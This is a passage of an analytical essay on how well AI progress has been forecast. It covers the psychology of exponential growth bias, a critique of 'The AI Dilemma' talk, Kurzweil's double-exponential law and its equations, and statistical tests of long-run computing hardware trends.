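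The largest error in the August grading was about public attention. The writers had expected many more people to see AI as an important issue, but the survey they used showed no increase. The AI Digest's respondents made the same mistake. Both relied on polls of what people consider the country's most important problem, and someone can worry a lot about AI while still naming inflation or immigration. The writers wonder if they should have chosen a better measure.

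Predictions that AI will take over a whole job, such as Hinton's about radiologists, have often been too early. In March 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said that AI could be writing 90 percent of code in three to six months and nearly all of it in twelve. Six months later, AI was not writing 90 percent of the code at most companies.

Some misses are much smaller. *2025 in AI predictions* includes one forecaster's prediction that a model about as good as o3, but small enough to fit in 256 gigabytes of memory, would come out by the third quarter of 2025. A comparable one came out in the fourth. In the same collection, the writer admits to underestimating language models, which solved a word puzzle the writer had expected them to fail.

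Nathan Benaich's yearly predictions have a longer record. His State of AI Report counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses among the 69 forecasts it made from 2018 to 2025. Like Kahn and Wiener's list for the year 2000, these forecasts will tend to make him look too hasty.

Some forecasters moved their dates for human-level AI later while test scores were rising. Lifland and Kokotajlo did so during 2025. On Metaculus, the median date for the first general AI system moved from about 2031 at the end of 2024 to about 2033 in early 2026. To count, a system has to do well on MMLU and programming tests, but also pass a long conversation test and assemble a complicated model car. Language models had already met the MMLU condition, so higher MMLU scores couldn't move the date earlier.

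### Are people too pessimistic about tests and too optimistic about use?

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has suggested that AI is becoming more impressive at the rate optimists predicted, but more useful only at the slower rate sceptics predicted. If so, we should expect people to underestimate AI's test scores and overestimate its effects on the world.

Forecasts of test scores have often been much too low and rarely much too high. The contests of 2021 and 2022 and the expert panel all produced large underestimates. The main exception is SWE-bench Verified, where both the AI Digest's respondents and *AI 2027* overestimated scores. The AI Digest's respondents were close on several other benchmarks. Whether forecasters underestimate scores seems to depend on who they are and whether they pay attention to recent results.

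There is less evidence about use, and revenue contradicts the hypothesis. The AI Digest's respondents expected faster AI progress than almost anyone, yet the three companies' revenue was nearly twice their median forecast. Part of the reason was that the survey gave an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, which included an OpenAI number from August 2024. The total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. But many respondents also assumed that revenue would double or triple in a year. Even tripling the correct figure would have given only $19.2 billion, whereas revenue grew almost fivefold, to $30.4 billion.

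Revenue may be different because a fairly small number of programmers and companies can spend a lot on AI, so it can rise quickly without most people changing what they do. For AI to replace a profession or become the public's main worry, a huge number of people have to change how they work or think. The forecasts that were too high were mostly about changes like these. This is only a guess from a handful of cases, though, and it doesn't easily explain the overestimate of how much AI speeds up researchers, because AI companies could adopt the tools at once.

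That error fits better with Naam's objection that benchmarks leave out the mess of real work. RE-Bench gives an AI system a tidy problem and quick feedback, while AI researchers deal with millions of lines of code and many tasks at once. Someone who correctly predicts that a system will outscore human experts on RE-Bench will still expect too much if they assume it can do those experts' jobs.

Epoch AI thinks people may forecast benchmark scores better than real-world effects partly because they have more data on benchmarks. Almost every new model comes with benchmark results, but forecasters had no long series of measurements of how much AI speeds up programmers or helps a beginner make a weapon. Revenue doesn't fit this explanation perfectly, since forecasters had revenue figures and still assumed revenue would grow much more slowly than it did.

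## Why do people misjudge growth that compounds?

Forecasters have often underestimated fast growth, such as in AI test scores and AI companies' revenue. One popular explanation is that people can't judge compounding growth by intuition. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) calls this mistake the "intuitive linear view". He argues that when people think about the next ten or hundred years, they assume the current pace of change will continue. A short stretch of an exponential curve looks almost straight, and people remember recent years best, so they don't notice that the pace has been rising.

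Kurzweil gives the internet as an example. In the 1980s it grew from 20,000 to 80,000 nodes in two years, and the general public didn't notice. A decade later it grew from 20 million to 80 million in two years, which was hard to miss, although the growth rate was the same.

Kurzweil also describes a panel on which a Nobel laureate said that self-replicating nanomachines were a hundred years away. He replied that this was reasonable at the current rate of progress, but that the rate was doubling every decade, so a hundred years of progress would take only 25. Those 25 years have now passed and nobody has built such machines, so allowing for compounding doesn't guarantee a more accurate forecast.

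### Guessing the next number

Exponential growth bias is psychologists' term for the tendency to underestimate compounding growth. In the best-known experiment, from 1975, Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria showed people a pollution index that rose from 3 in 1970 to 148 in 1974, multiplying by about 2.7 each year, and asked what it would be in 1979. At the same growth rate the answer is about 22,000, whereas adding the last year's increase five more times gives only 613. Ninety percent of the participants guessed less than half of the 22,000.

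*Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points* (Wagenaar and Timmers, 1978) reports that most participants multiply by a constant factor rather than draw a straight line, but the factor is much too small. In the earlier experiments, their growth exponent was typically less than a fifth of the true one. For the pollution index, that means multiplying by about 1.2 each year instead of 2.7. Seeing a longer series of data didn't help.

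Hamann (2022) argues in *On getting it right by being wrong* that the 1975 experiment was flawed even though it reached the right conclusion. A lot of other evidence supports that conclusion.

In *Exponential Growth Bias and Household Finance*, Stango and Zinman (2009) looked for the bias in surveys of American households from 1977 and 1983, which included a question about the interest rate on a loan. Their companion paper, *Fuzzy Math and Red Ink*, reports that when the repayments implied a rate of 50 percent a year, the typical person guessed about 20 percent. Households with a larger bias borrowed more and saved less than otherwise similar ones.

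The loan question doesn't cleanly test how people judge compounding. Suppose you borrow $1,000 and pay back $100 a month for a year. The $200 you pay in interest is 20 percent of the loan, but the annual rate is about 35 percent, mainly because you return part of the money every month and don't have the use of the full $1,000 all year. Someone could miss that without misjudging compounding. Stango and Zinman think the same bias makes people underestimate how much an investment will be worth, which is closer to what a technology forecaster has to estimate.

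*Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (Lammers, Crusius and Gast, 2020) reports three experiments run in the second half of March 2020 with Americans recruited online. Coronavirus cases in the United States were then doubling about every three days. In the first experiment, participants guessed the total number of cases on each of five recent days. Their average guesses formed nearly a straight line, too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, and they underestimated the growth over the period by 46 percent. Conservatives underestimated it more than liberals, so the guesses probably also depended on what people had heard about the virus.

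In *Intuition and exponential growth*, Schonger and Sele (2021) asked people how many disease cases a country would have after 30 days if it started with about a thousand. They told one group that cases grew by 26 percent a day. The right answer was about a million, but the group's median guess was 15,000. They told a second group that cases doubled every three days, which is the same growth rate. That group's median guess was 256,000, still far too low but 17 times as high. Forecasters usually express AI trends as doubling times, so they may already be avoiding some of this error.

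None of these questions involved growth that speeds up. In the closest one, Schonger and Sele asked how many cases the country would avoid by cutting its daily growth from 26 to 9 percent. The correct answer was about 986,000, but the median guess was 8,600. People who misjudge a single change in a growth rate this badly would probably also struggle with a rate that keeps rising.

### Do training and better charts help?

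Experiments have had mixed results on whether explaining the bias is enough to correct it. Wagenaar and Sagaria found that knowing more mathematics or having experience with growing quantities made no difference. But in the second coronavirus experiment, three sentences of instruction partly corrected people's guesses. In the third, everyone learned the current number of cases and the doubling time, then estimated the number fifteen days later. The final estimates of participants who worked it out in three-day steps were 2.7 times as high as the estimates of those who guessed in one go. Lammers and colleagues suspect that their instructions worked better than earlier ones because people were worried about the virus and had seen it spread quickly elsewhere.

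Another approach is to show people the inverse of a growing quantity, which shrinks as the quantity grows. Population density, for example, can be shown as the amount of land per person. When Timmers and Wagenaar tried this approach in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, people made considerably smaller errors, but only about a quarter of those who saw numbers extrapolated them correctly.

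The evidence on whether expertise helps is also mixed. Melnik-Leroy, Aidokas and colleagues (2023), in *Is my visualization better than yours?*, tested 95 students in Vilnius, about half in computer science and half in foreign languages. The two groups did about equally well before a short lesson, and the computer science students learned more from it. But Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022), in *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs*, tested 521 people and found that those who knew more mathematics underestimated exponential growth less.

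People may not realise that they need help estimating compound growth. In *Misperception of Exponential Growth*, Cordes, Foltice and Langer (2019) offered participants help with the arithmetic. The amount participants would pay for this help had little to do with how much it would improve their answers.

Logarithmic charts might also help, because exponential growth appears on them as a straight line, which people are good at extending. Hutzler and colleagues (2021), in *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, found that people estimated the growth of an epidemic more accurately from log charts than from ordinary ones. Other researchers found the opposite, even among professional ecologists. Melnik-Leroy and colleagues think the results differ because some studies asked people to predict a trend and others asked them to read values off the chart.

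Their own results fit that explanation. They showed students made-up coronavirus data for three countries and asked whether cases in the Czech Republic would grow like those in Spain or Finland. On the log chart, 96 percent got it right, compared with 60 percent on the ordinary chart. But when asked how many cases Spain had on a particular day, only 42 percent were right on the log chart, compared with 86 percent on the ordinary one. Many students took the point halfway between 100 and 1,000 to be 500, when on a log scale it is about 300. The log chart also made them overestimate when they had to predict a number. A forecaster who can easily calculate the answer shouldn't rely on the look of either chart.

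### Can one mistake make forecasts both too early and too late?

Suppose a measure of AI progress starts at 1 and doubles every year, reaching 2^t after t years. A forecaster instead expects it to rise by 3 points a year, to 1 + 3t. After one year the forecast is 4, but the measure is only 2. The forecast stays too high for about three and a half years and is too low after that. The table shows how this affects predicted dates.

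| Level | Year the forecaster expects it | Year it happens |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 2 | 2.8 |
| 100 | 33 | 6.6 |
| 1,000 | 333 | 10 |

The same assumption makes the forecaster about ten months too early for level 7 and 323 years too late for level 1,000.

This works only because the line starts out much steeper than the curve. In the year before the forecast, the measure rose by just half a point, from 0.5 to 1. A forecaster who extended that pace would draw a line that rises by half a point a year, which is below the curve from the beginning, so all of their dates would be too late. The intuitive linear view therefore can't produce forecasts that are too early unless the forecaster also expects too much at the start.

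Kurzweil seems to recognise this, because he gives a separate reason for each error. He thinks people overestimate what is possible in the short term because they leave out necessary details, and underestimate the long term because they ignore exponential growth.

The claim that people overestimate a technology's effects in the short run and underestimate them in the long run is usually called Amara's law, after Roy Amara, who ran the Institute for the Future, a forecasting organisation in California, in the 1970s and 1980s. It is unclear when he first said it, but the idea predates his time running the institute. In his 1965 book *Libraries of the Future*, the computer scientist J. C. R. Licklider called it "a modern maxim" that people overestimate what can be done in one year and underestimate what can be done in five or ten.

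Licklider's version can be proved wrong because it specifies time spans. It implies that Herbert Simon should have underestimated what computers could do in ten years, but his chess forecast was far too early. Amara's version is consistent with this example only because it doesn't define the short run. Without that definition, it fits almost any forecast that turns out too early or too late, and a forecaster can't use it to decide which way to move a date.

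### "The AI Dilemma"

In March 2023, shortly before OpenAI released GPT-4, Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin gave a talk called "The AI Dilemma". They had founded the Center for Humane Technology, which campaigns about the harms of social media. They argued that AI had been improving exponentially and was now starting to improve itself, which would make its progress double-exponential.

Raskin gave several examples of AI improving itself. Researchers had got a language model to generate its own training data and keep whatever improved its test score. Another model had made 25 percent of programs run 2.5 times faster. Raskin also said OpenAI had built Whisper, which transcribes speech, to turn YouTube videos, podcasts and radio into more training text.

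Raskin was at least partly right about Whisper. In 2024 the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI had used it to transcribe more than a million hours of YouTube videos. But a company gains new data from transcribing the same videos only once, so transcription provides one large boost rather than a growth rate that keeps rising. The improvement to programs was modest. Speeding up a quarter of them by that much would cut the total running time by 15 percent, if all the programs originally took the same time to run. Raskin acknowledged that nobody had fully applied the method to AI itself.

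Even if AI improves AI, progress isn't necessarily double exponential. Raskin said that "nukes don't make stronger nukes" but AI makes stronger AI. That describes compounding, which produces an ordinary exponential. Money in a savings account also makes more money, and at a constant interest rate it grows exponentially. For it to grow double-exponentially, the interest rate would have to rise exponentially too.

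Harris and Raskin used a chart of how long AI had taken to reach human level on various tests to show that progress was speeding up. The first tests took about 20 years, while by 2020 AI was beating new ones almost as fast as people could create them. But a chart that ends in 2020 can show a test from 2015 as beaten only if AI beat it within five years. Unless the chart also includes tests that AI hadn't beaten, this alone will make the times for recent tests look short. The times also depend on how close AI was to human level when people created each test. If AI started out closer on newer tests, it would beat them sooner without improving any faster.

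Harris and Raskin also said that even experts on exponentials are bad at predicting AI. Their example was the maths score in Jacob Steinhardt's contest, which rose in under a year to about the level forecasters had expected after four years. They reported this correctly but left out the contest's question about altered pictures, on which forecasters had predicted slightly more progress than occurred.

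The forecasters had allowed for compounding. They expected the maths score to rise from 6.9 percent to 12.7 percent by June 2022. A straight line through those two figures would have reached about 33 percent in June 2025, but they predicted 52 percent. They were wrong because the score jumped, and someone who understood exponentials perfectly could have made the same mistake.

Raskin then forecast that AI would probably reach 100 percent on these problems in 2023. The best scores that summer fell well short of that.

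He said that checking Twitter several times a day to keep up with new developments was "what it feels like to live in the double exponential". But ordinary exponential growth could feel much the same, because it also brings a bigger increase each year than the last. And if people are as bad at perceiving these curves as Harris and Raskin said, we shouldn't trust their sense of which curve they are on.

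### Errors the bias doesn't explain

Most of the experiments asked people for a quick estimate. Serious AI forecasters can plot the data on a log scale and calculate the doubling time, and simple trend extrapolation has done at least as well as most individual forecasters. The bias therefore better explains why the public or politicians underestimate AI than why forecasters do.

Linear extrapolation doesn't explain some of the forecasters' errors. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expected METR's time horizon to rise from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in the last eight months of 2026, but not to reach eight hours until 2030. Even if it kept rising by only 1.9 hours every eight months, it would reach eight hours in 2028. The experts must therefore have expected progress to slow down or answered the two questions without comparing them.

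The bias can't explain Simon's and Minsky's famous early forecasts either. Underestimating growth makes predicted dates too late, but theirs were too early, and they had no measured trend to misread.

People who know about the bias can also overcorrect. The blog post *Why The World Is Underestimating AI Progress* compares AI to the early days of Covid, when people who extended the trend from a few hundred cases were right to worry and much of the press was too calm. The post gives the doubling time of AI's time horizon as seven months, but rounds this to two doublings a year to get a millionfold increase in a decade. Doubling every seven months would give an increase of about 145,000-fold, so the rounding made the answer about seven times too big.

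The writer concedes that the case for continued exponential growth is weaker for AI than it was for Covid, and even Covid didn't keep growing at the same rate for long. Participants in the third coronavirus experiment learned that US cases were doubling every three days, which would mean a 32-fold increase over fifteen days. In the fifteen days after 25 March, confirmed cases rose about sevenfold, as people stayed at home and the spread slowed. Someone with no exponential growth bias who continued the trend would have predicted more than four times as many cases as were confirmed.

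People would find exponential growth just as hard to judge if AI progress were slowing down. This difficulty may be a good reason to distrust a sceptic's intuition that nothing dramatic will happen soon, but it isn't evidence that something will. To find out whether progress is accelerating, researchers have to measure whether the growth rate has risen over time.

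## What is Kurzweil's claim of double-exponential growth?

Kurzweil says the growth rate of computing power rose throughout the twentieth century. For his 2001 essay, he plotted how many instructions per second $1,000 would buy, after inflation, using 49 well-known calculators and computers. On a log chart, the points curved upward instead of forming a straight line. He concluded that the doubling time was three years from 1910 to 1950, two years from 1950 to 1966, and about one year by 2001.

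Under Moore's law, the number of transistors on a chip doubles every two years. Kurzweil argues that smaller circuits also run twice as fast, so computing power quadruples in two years, which is the same as doubling every year.

Kurzweil explains the curve with the law of accelerating returns, which he introduced in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) and developed in the 2001 essay and *The Singularity Is Near* (2005).

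### Better tools, new paradigms and more money

The law starts from the idea that people use the best tools they have to make better ones. In Edge's *WHAT'S YOUR LAW?* (2004), Kurzweil writes that engineers designed the first computers on paper and assembled them by hand. By 2004 they were designing new computers on existing ones, which worked out many of the details automatically. He thinks biological evolution sped up in a similar way, with early life taking billions of years to develop and our species only hundreds of thousands.

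Kurzweil says each technological approach, or paradigm, follows an S-curve. It improves slowly, then quickly, and then levels off as it nears its limits. He argues that by then people will have found another paradigm to replace it, so overall progress stays exponential. He counts five paradigms in computing: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. Moore's law describes only the last of these. In 2001 he expected Moore's law to end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to take over.

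That gives exponential growth, but not double-exponential growth. Kurzweil attributes the extra acceleration mainly to spending. As computers become more cost-effective, people invest more in developing them, which adds what he calls a second level of exponential growth.

Kurzweil claims that the overall rate of technical progress doubles every decade. This alone makes total progress grow exponentially, like savings at a constant interest rate, rather than double-exponentially. His double-exponential claim is that the acceleration is also speeding up, but his best-known figure doesn't depend on it. He says the twenty-first century will bring about 20,000 years of progress at the 2001 rate. Doubling the rate every decade gives that number if each decade's progress is calculated at the rate reached by its end. If the rate rises smoothly, the total is about 15,000 years.

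### Turning the law into an equation

Kurzweil's mathematical model has two main quantities. V is the computing power that a given amount of money buys, and W is the world's knowledge of how to build computers. He assumes that computing power is proportional to knowledge:

V = aW

He also assumes that people gain new knowledge at a rate proportional to the computing power they have:

dW/dt = bV

Here a and b are constants, and dW/dt is the speed at which knowledge increases. Putting the first equation into the second gives dW/dt = abW. Knowledge therefore grows in proportion to how much of it there already is, which is plain exponential growth:

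W = W₀ × e^(abt)

W₀ is the knowledge at the start, and the growth rate, ab, never changes. To make it rise, Kurzweil adds N, the money spent on computation. Knowledge now increases at the rate bNV, and spending itself rises exponentially, as N₀e^(ct). The equation becomes

dW/dt = abN₀e^(ct) × W

The growth rate is everything that multiplies W on the right-hand side, so it rises exponentially along with spending. The solution is

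W = W₀ × exp[k(e^(ct) − 1)], where k = abN₀/c

This is a double exponential because the exponent itself grows exponentially. Computing power follows the same curve, since it is proportional to knowledge.

The formula that Kurzweil printed in 2001, (B^(Ct))^(Dt), simplifies to B^(CDt²). Its growth rate rises by the same amount each year, so it is not a double exponential, whose growth rate would rise by the same percentage each year. He gives a proper double exponential in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), the appendix to *The Singularity Is Near*.

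### What has to be true for the equation to work

Kurzweil calls his assumption about knowledge and computing power conservative, because independent inventions multiply each other's benefits. If one invention doubles a computer's speed and another triples it, together they make it six times as fast.

But the model also assumes constant returns to knowledge, meaning that discoveries never get harder to make. If knowledge doubles, and computing power with it, while spending stays the same, discoveries arrive exactly twice as fast. If they arrived somewhat less than twice as fast because the easy ideas had gone, growth would settle into a plain exponential, even with spending still rising exponentially. If they arrived more than twice as fast, growth would be hyperbolic and reach infinity at a finite date. The model gives a double exponential only if the rate exactly doubles, so the result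 depends heavily on whether research gets harder as a field advances.

Spending also has to rise exponentially without end. It can't outgrow the economy forever, because eventually no money would be left for anything else. If spending levelled off, computing power would keep growing exponentially at the rate it had reached, but that rate would stop rising.

Kurzweil's equation also doesn't match his explanation of it. He says people spend more on computers *because* computers get better, but in the equation spending rises on a fixed schedule, however good computers are. In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, the roboticist Hans Moravec considered a model closer to Kurzweil's explanation. He supposed that knowledge increases both the power of each computer and the number of computers, so total computing power is proportional to the square of knowledge, W², and growth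 is hyperbolic.

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, Kurzweil rejects hyperbolic growth. He finds it hard to imagine infinite knowledge in a world with apparently finite matter and energy, and he says the data so far fit a double exponential. The objection about infinity is reasonable, but it shows only that hyperbolic growth must eventually stop, which is also true of plain exponential growth in a finite world.

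He then also derives a double exponential from network effects instead of spending. He argues that doubling the Internet's size makes it more useful to each user, but not twice as useful, so he models its value to each user as the logarithm of its size. Adding a similar term to the model gives dW/dt = W + W log W. Moravec tried the same equation in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* and found that it produces a double exponential. But when he squared the logarithmic factor, a small change because logarithms grow slowly, W again reached infinity at a finite date.

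### A growth rate that doubles every 45 years

Kurzweil's doubling times imply that the growth rate of computing power itself doubled about every 45 years. Computing power was doubling every three years in 1930, the middle of his first period, and every year in 2001, so the growth rate tripled in 71 years. Tripling is about 1.58 doublings, and 71 divided by 1.58 is about 45.

A double-exponential curve through those two points gives a doubling time of 1.9 years in 1958, the middle of Kurzweil's second period. A hyperbolic curve through the same points gives 2.2 years. Both are close to his figure of two years. Three rounded numbers can't really distinguish between the curves, which lead to very different forecasts. The table continues both from 2001, alongside a plain exponential.

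| Year | Doubling time, exponential | Doubling time, double exponential | Doubling time, hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 2011 | 12 months | 10.3 months | 8.6 months |
| 2021 | 12 months | 8.8 months | 5.2 months |
| 2031 | 12 months | 7.5 months | 1.9 months |
| 2041 | 12 months | 6.5 months | none: infinite in 2036 |

On the double exponential, the doubling time falls by only about 14 percent per decade, which is very hard to detect over a short period. Between 2001 and 2011, computing power on that curve would grow about 1,800-fold. A plain exponential with a doubling time of about 11 months would grow by the same amount, and the two curves would never be more than about 16 percent apart in that decade. Two computers on sale in the same year can easily differ by more than that in value for money. So a decade of rapid growth isn't evidence for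 a double exponential.

The difference grows over longer periods. By 2041, the double exponential would have produced about 55 doublings since 2001, compared with 40 for annual doubling, so computing power would be roughly 40,000 times greater than under annual doubling.

The formula Kurzweil fitted to his data implies slightly less acceleration than his round figures do. Under the formula, the growth rate doubles about every 57 years, and the doubling time in 2001 is 1.2 years.

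Either rate of acceleration is much slower than his model predicts. In the model, the growth rate doubles whenever spending doubles, so a growth rate that doubles every 45 years would require spending to rise only about 1.5 percent a year. Kurzweil expected it to rise much faster. In 2005 he wrote that the world was spending more than $100 billion a year on computation, and he thought $1 trillion a year by 2030 was a conservative estimate. If spending grew tenfold, the model's growth rate would too, from one doubling a year to ten. But his fitted formula raises the growth rate by only about a third over those 25 years. The acceleration in his data may be real, but the model doesn't explain its size. Diminishing returns might explain why the extra money bought so little acceleration, but then the model would no longer predict a double exponential.

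### A straight line in 2024

Kurzweil often describes his law as plain exponential growth, without the second level of growth. In remarks transcribed by the Computer History Museum (2013), he says that measures of information technology, such as computing power per dollar, grow exponentially. He illustrates this by comparing thirty steps of one, which take you to 30, with thirty doublings, which take you to a billion.

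In the introduction to his latest book, *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil describes the computing power that a dollar could buy from 1939 to 2023 as "a roughly straight line" on a log scale, which means the doubling time is roughly constant. He now gives it as about sixteen months. He also says a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing power when he was writing as it did in 2005, which works out to the same pace.

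Sixteen months is longer than the one year he gave in 2001, and his 2001 formula gives about eleven months for 2024. The two books' figures may be based on different types of machine, so this comparison alone doesn't show that growth has slowed. But anyone who cites Kurzweil for double-exponential growth in computing is relying on his earlier work.

### How he gets to 2029

Kurzweil has predicted since 1999 that AI will reach human level by 2029, which he usually defines as passing a valid Turing test. He has a bet on this prediction with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor, under rules that he considers much stricter than usual. According to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), he has also often made the stronger claim that AI will match people at everything they can do by 2029.

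He begins with hardware. In 2001 he estimated that the brain has 100 billion neurons with 1,000 connections each, and that each connection performs 200 calculations per second, for a total of 2 × 10¹⁶. In 2005 he lowered the estimate to 10¹⁶, which he thought was enough to reproduce what each region of the brain does. Both times, he expected $1,000 to buy that much computing power in about 2023.

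Kurzweil argues that even a large error in the estimate of the brain's computing power would move the date by only a few years. Simulating every neuron in detail would take about 10¹⁹ calculations per second, according to *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*. That is a thousand times the original estimate, but his formula predicts that much computing power by the early 2030s.

Kurzweil's double exponential makes little difference to when $1,000 buys the computing power of a human brain. His formula gives 2023, and it would give 2026 if the growth rate had stopped rising in 2001. The difference is much larger for later dates. The formula has $1,000 buying the combined power of ten billion human brains in 2049, but without further acceleration this would take until 2066.

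Kurzweil calls hardware "necessary but not sufficient" for intelligence. In 2001 he thought the most promising way to get the software was to copy the design of the brain, eventually by sending billions of tiny robots through its blood vessels to scan it from inside. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015) reconstructs his argument that this would happen in time. The resolution of brain scanners and the amount of data they produced were both doubling every year. Researchers were quickly turning the data into working models, so he concluded that their understanding of the brain was growing exponentially too.

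O'Keefe (2013), in *Can we reverse-engineer the brain?*, asked Kurzweil how long it would take to build a working artificial brain. He again answered 2029, and said that hardware and software were both progressing exponentially. But exponential growth gives a date only if you know the starting level, the target and the doubling time. Kurzweil estimated all three for hardware. For software he had doubling times for scanners and databases, which measure how much data researchers have rather than how well they understand it. AI Impacts similarly objects that Kurzweil argues software will develop fast, but never compares its speed with that of hardware or gives a timescale in years. The 2029 date therefore assumes that software keeps pace with hardware.

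The success of neural networks gives that assumption some support. Kurzweil writes in 2024 that researchers had the basic idea by the 1960s, but that networks with many layers needed more computing power and data than anyone could afford. Computing power per dollar then rose about 2.8 billion-fold between 1969 and 2016, and these networks began to work. In this case better hardware made better software possible, without anyone scanning a brain in detail. In 2001 Kurzweil had mentioned training neural networks to read as a possible route, though he thought copying the brain was more promising. He has kept the same date even though the most likely route has changed.

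### How he gets to 2045

Kurzweil uses "the singularity" to mean a period of change so fast and profound that people today can't comprehend it. The word comes from mathematics, where it can describe a point at which a function goes to infinity, but he uses it as a metaphor and says that growth rates will stay finite. That is consistent with a double exponential, which is finite at every date.

Kurzweil dated the singularity to 2045 by comparing the computing power the world would add each year with that of all human brains, as AI Impacts traces through his 2005 book. He assumed ten billion people with brains of 10¹⁶ calculations per second each, or 10²⁶ in total. He expected $1,000 to buy at least 10¹⁷ calculations per second in the early 2030s, so a world spending a trillion dollars a year would add at least 10²⁶ each year, as much as all human brains combined. He didn't consider this a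 big enough change to count as the singularity. By the mid-2040s, he expected $1,000 to buy 10²⁶, so the same spending would add a billion times the power of all human brains every year. He set the singularity at that point, although the formula in the book's appendix doesn't reach 10²⁶ for $1,000 until about 2049.

AI Impacts questions why the threshold should be a billion. If machines as capable as people added the equivalent of the whole human race each year in the early 2030s, that would surely be a profound disruption already. A billion might make sense as an upper limit by which something drastic must have happened, but it doesn't identify a particular year.

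The 2045 date also depends much more on acceleration than 2029 does. Kurzweil's range for the early 2030s runs from 10¹⁷ to about 10²⁰ calculations per second for $1,000, so reaching 10²⁶ would take 20 to 30 doublings. If computing power doubled once a year, it would double only about 14 times by 2045. At the sixteen-month doubling time in his 2024 book, 20 doublings would take nearly 27 years, and the world would not reach his threshold until the late 2050s at the earliest, unless it spent far more than a trillion dollars a year. Kurzweil still gives 2045 in that book and says the singularity is on schedule, but he now expects people to expand their minds "many millions-fold" by then, rather than the billionfold he used to predict.

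## Does computing hardware show double-exponential growth?

Computing hardware is the best test of Kurzweil's claim, because his theory started there and the records go back more than a century. Hardware improved much faster at the end of the twentieth century than at the beginning. It is harder to tell whether the growth rate rose smoothly, as a double exponential requires, or in a few jumps. Several kinds of hardware have improved more slowly since the early 2000s.

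Moravec (1998), in *Faster than exponential growth in computing power*, plotted how much computing power $1,000 would buy, using 150 machines built from 1900 to 1997. By his count, calculating speed rose a thousandfold from 1900 to 1940 and a millionfold from 1940 to 1980. After that, computing power per dollar rose a thousandfold every ten years. The doubling time therefore fell from about four years to two and then to one. But many kinds of curve bend upward like this, and Moravec's chart can't show which one is right.

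### Six measures of progress

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011) ran the most direct statistical test in *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*. They used data that Koh and Magee of MIT had published in 2006 on how well people could store, send and process information. For each task, the data included one measure of performance and one of performance per inflation-adjusted dollar.

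| Task | Performance | Performance for the money | Technologies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storage | Data per unit of volume | Data per dollar | Punch cards, tapes, disks |
| Transmission | Data per second | Data per second, per kilometre and dollar | Single, coaxial and optical cables |
| Calculation | Instructions per second | Instructions per second, per dollar | Mechanical calculators to supercomputers |

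Five of the six series start in the nineteenth century. They contain only record-setting values, so a 1985 computer slower than one from 1980 would not appear. Nagy and colleagues therefore needed data only on the best machines, not on every machine ever sold.

Koh and Magee fitted a straight line to each series on a log chart, which assumes a constant doubling time. Their method also treated the points as independent, but neighbouring records often come from the same technology. If one record is above the trend, the next probably will be too. Treating them as separate evidence makes the result look more certain than it is. Nagy and colleagues corrected for this by allowing the errors to be correlated, with weaker correlation between records further apart in time.

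They then fitted a more flexible curve:

y = (1 + λ(α + βt))^(1/λ)

Here y is performance, t is time, α and β set the curve's starting level and pace, and λ sets how the curve bends. When λ is close to zero, growth is exponential, and when λ is positive, growth is slower than exponential. When λ is negative, growth is hyperbolic, which means the doubling time falls by the same amount every year until it reaches zero, when y becomes infinite.

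If λ is −0.1, the doubling time shrinks by about 25 days a year, so a doubling time of two years would reach zero after 29 years.

The best value of λ was negative and statistically significantly different from zero for all six measures, so Nagy and colleagues could reject a constant exponential for each of them. The dates at which the curves became infinite were far too uncertain to be meaningful.

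Each pair of measures covers much the same technologies, so the six results aren't independent confirmations. The calculation measure also includes supercomputers, so some of its growth could have come from people paying for bigger machines. But growth in instructions per second per dollar sped up too, so bigger budgets can't be the whole explanation.

### Four curves through the same points

Rejecting a constant exponential doesn't prove that growth is double exponential. Nagy and colleagues compared the exponential with three alternatives: the hyperbola above, Kurzweil's double exponential, and a piecewise exponential, which switches from one constant growth rate to another. They estimated the date of the switch from the data, because people who pick the date themselves can support almost any conclusion.

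A curve with more adjustable numbers usually fits better, even when the extra flexibility only helps it follow random noise. To allow for this, they used the Bayesian information criterion, or BIC:

BIC = k × ln(n) − 2 × ln(L)

L measures how probable the observed data would be if the curve were right, k is the number of adjustable numbers, and n is the number of data points. A lower score is better. With 30 data points, for example, an extra adjustable number improves the score only if it makes the data at least 5.5 times as probable. The exponential has four adjustable numbers, the hyperbola and double exponential have five, and the piecewise exponential has six, including those that describe the errors.

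The piecewise exponential scored better than the hyperbola on every measure except data per second. The double exponential scored worse than the hyperbola on four of the six measures and came third overall. But the differences between the three were too small to rank them with confidence, and Nagy and colleagues wrote that the double exponential might still predict best. The curves are very close together over the years with data and diverge widely afterwards.

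They were wary of the piecewise exponential despite its good scores. If growth has changed pace once, it could do so again, and the curve doesn't predict when. They also offered a possible explanation for the hyperbola. An innovation with many requirements can arrive only when the last of them is ready, and under some further assumptions this leads to the formula above. However, λ can then be positive, zero or negative, so the theory is compatible with growth that slows, stays constant or speeds up.

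A fairer test would fit each curve to the earlier data and see how well it predicts the later data. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues did this for 62 technologies in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2012), though they tested different rules. These included a version of Moore's law in which costs fall at a steady rate over time, and Wright's law, in which costs fall by a fixed percentage each time the total number of units ever made doubles. The two did about equally well. An engineering professor outside the project told MIT News that this was surprising.

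This is because production had also grown exponentially. If total production doubles every three years, costs that fall by a fixed percentage with each doubling also fall by a fixed percentage every three years. Past data therefore can't show what would happen to costs if companies suddenly made far more computers, and Kurzweil's argument that rising investment speeds up progress depends on that.

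### A jump around the Second World War

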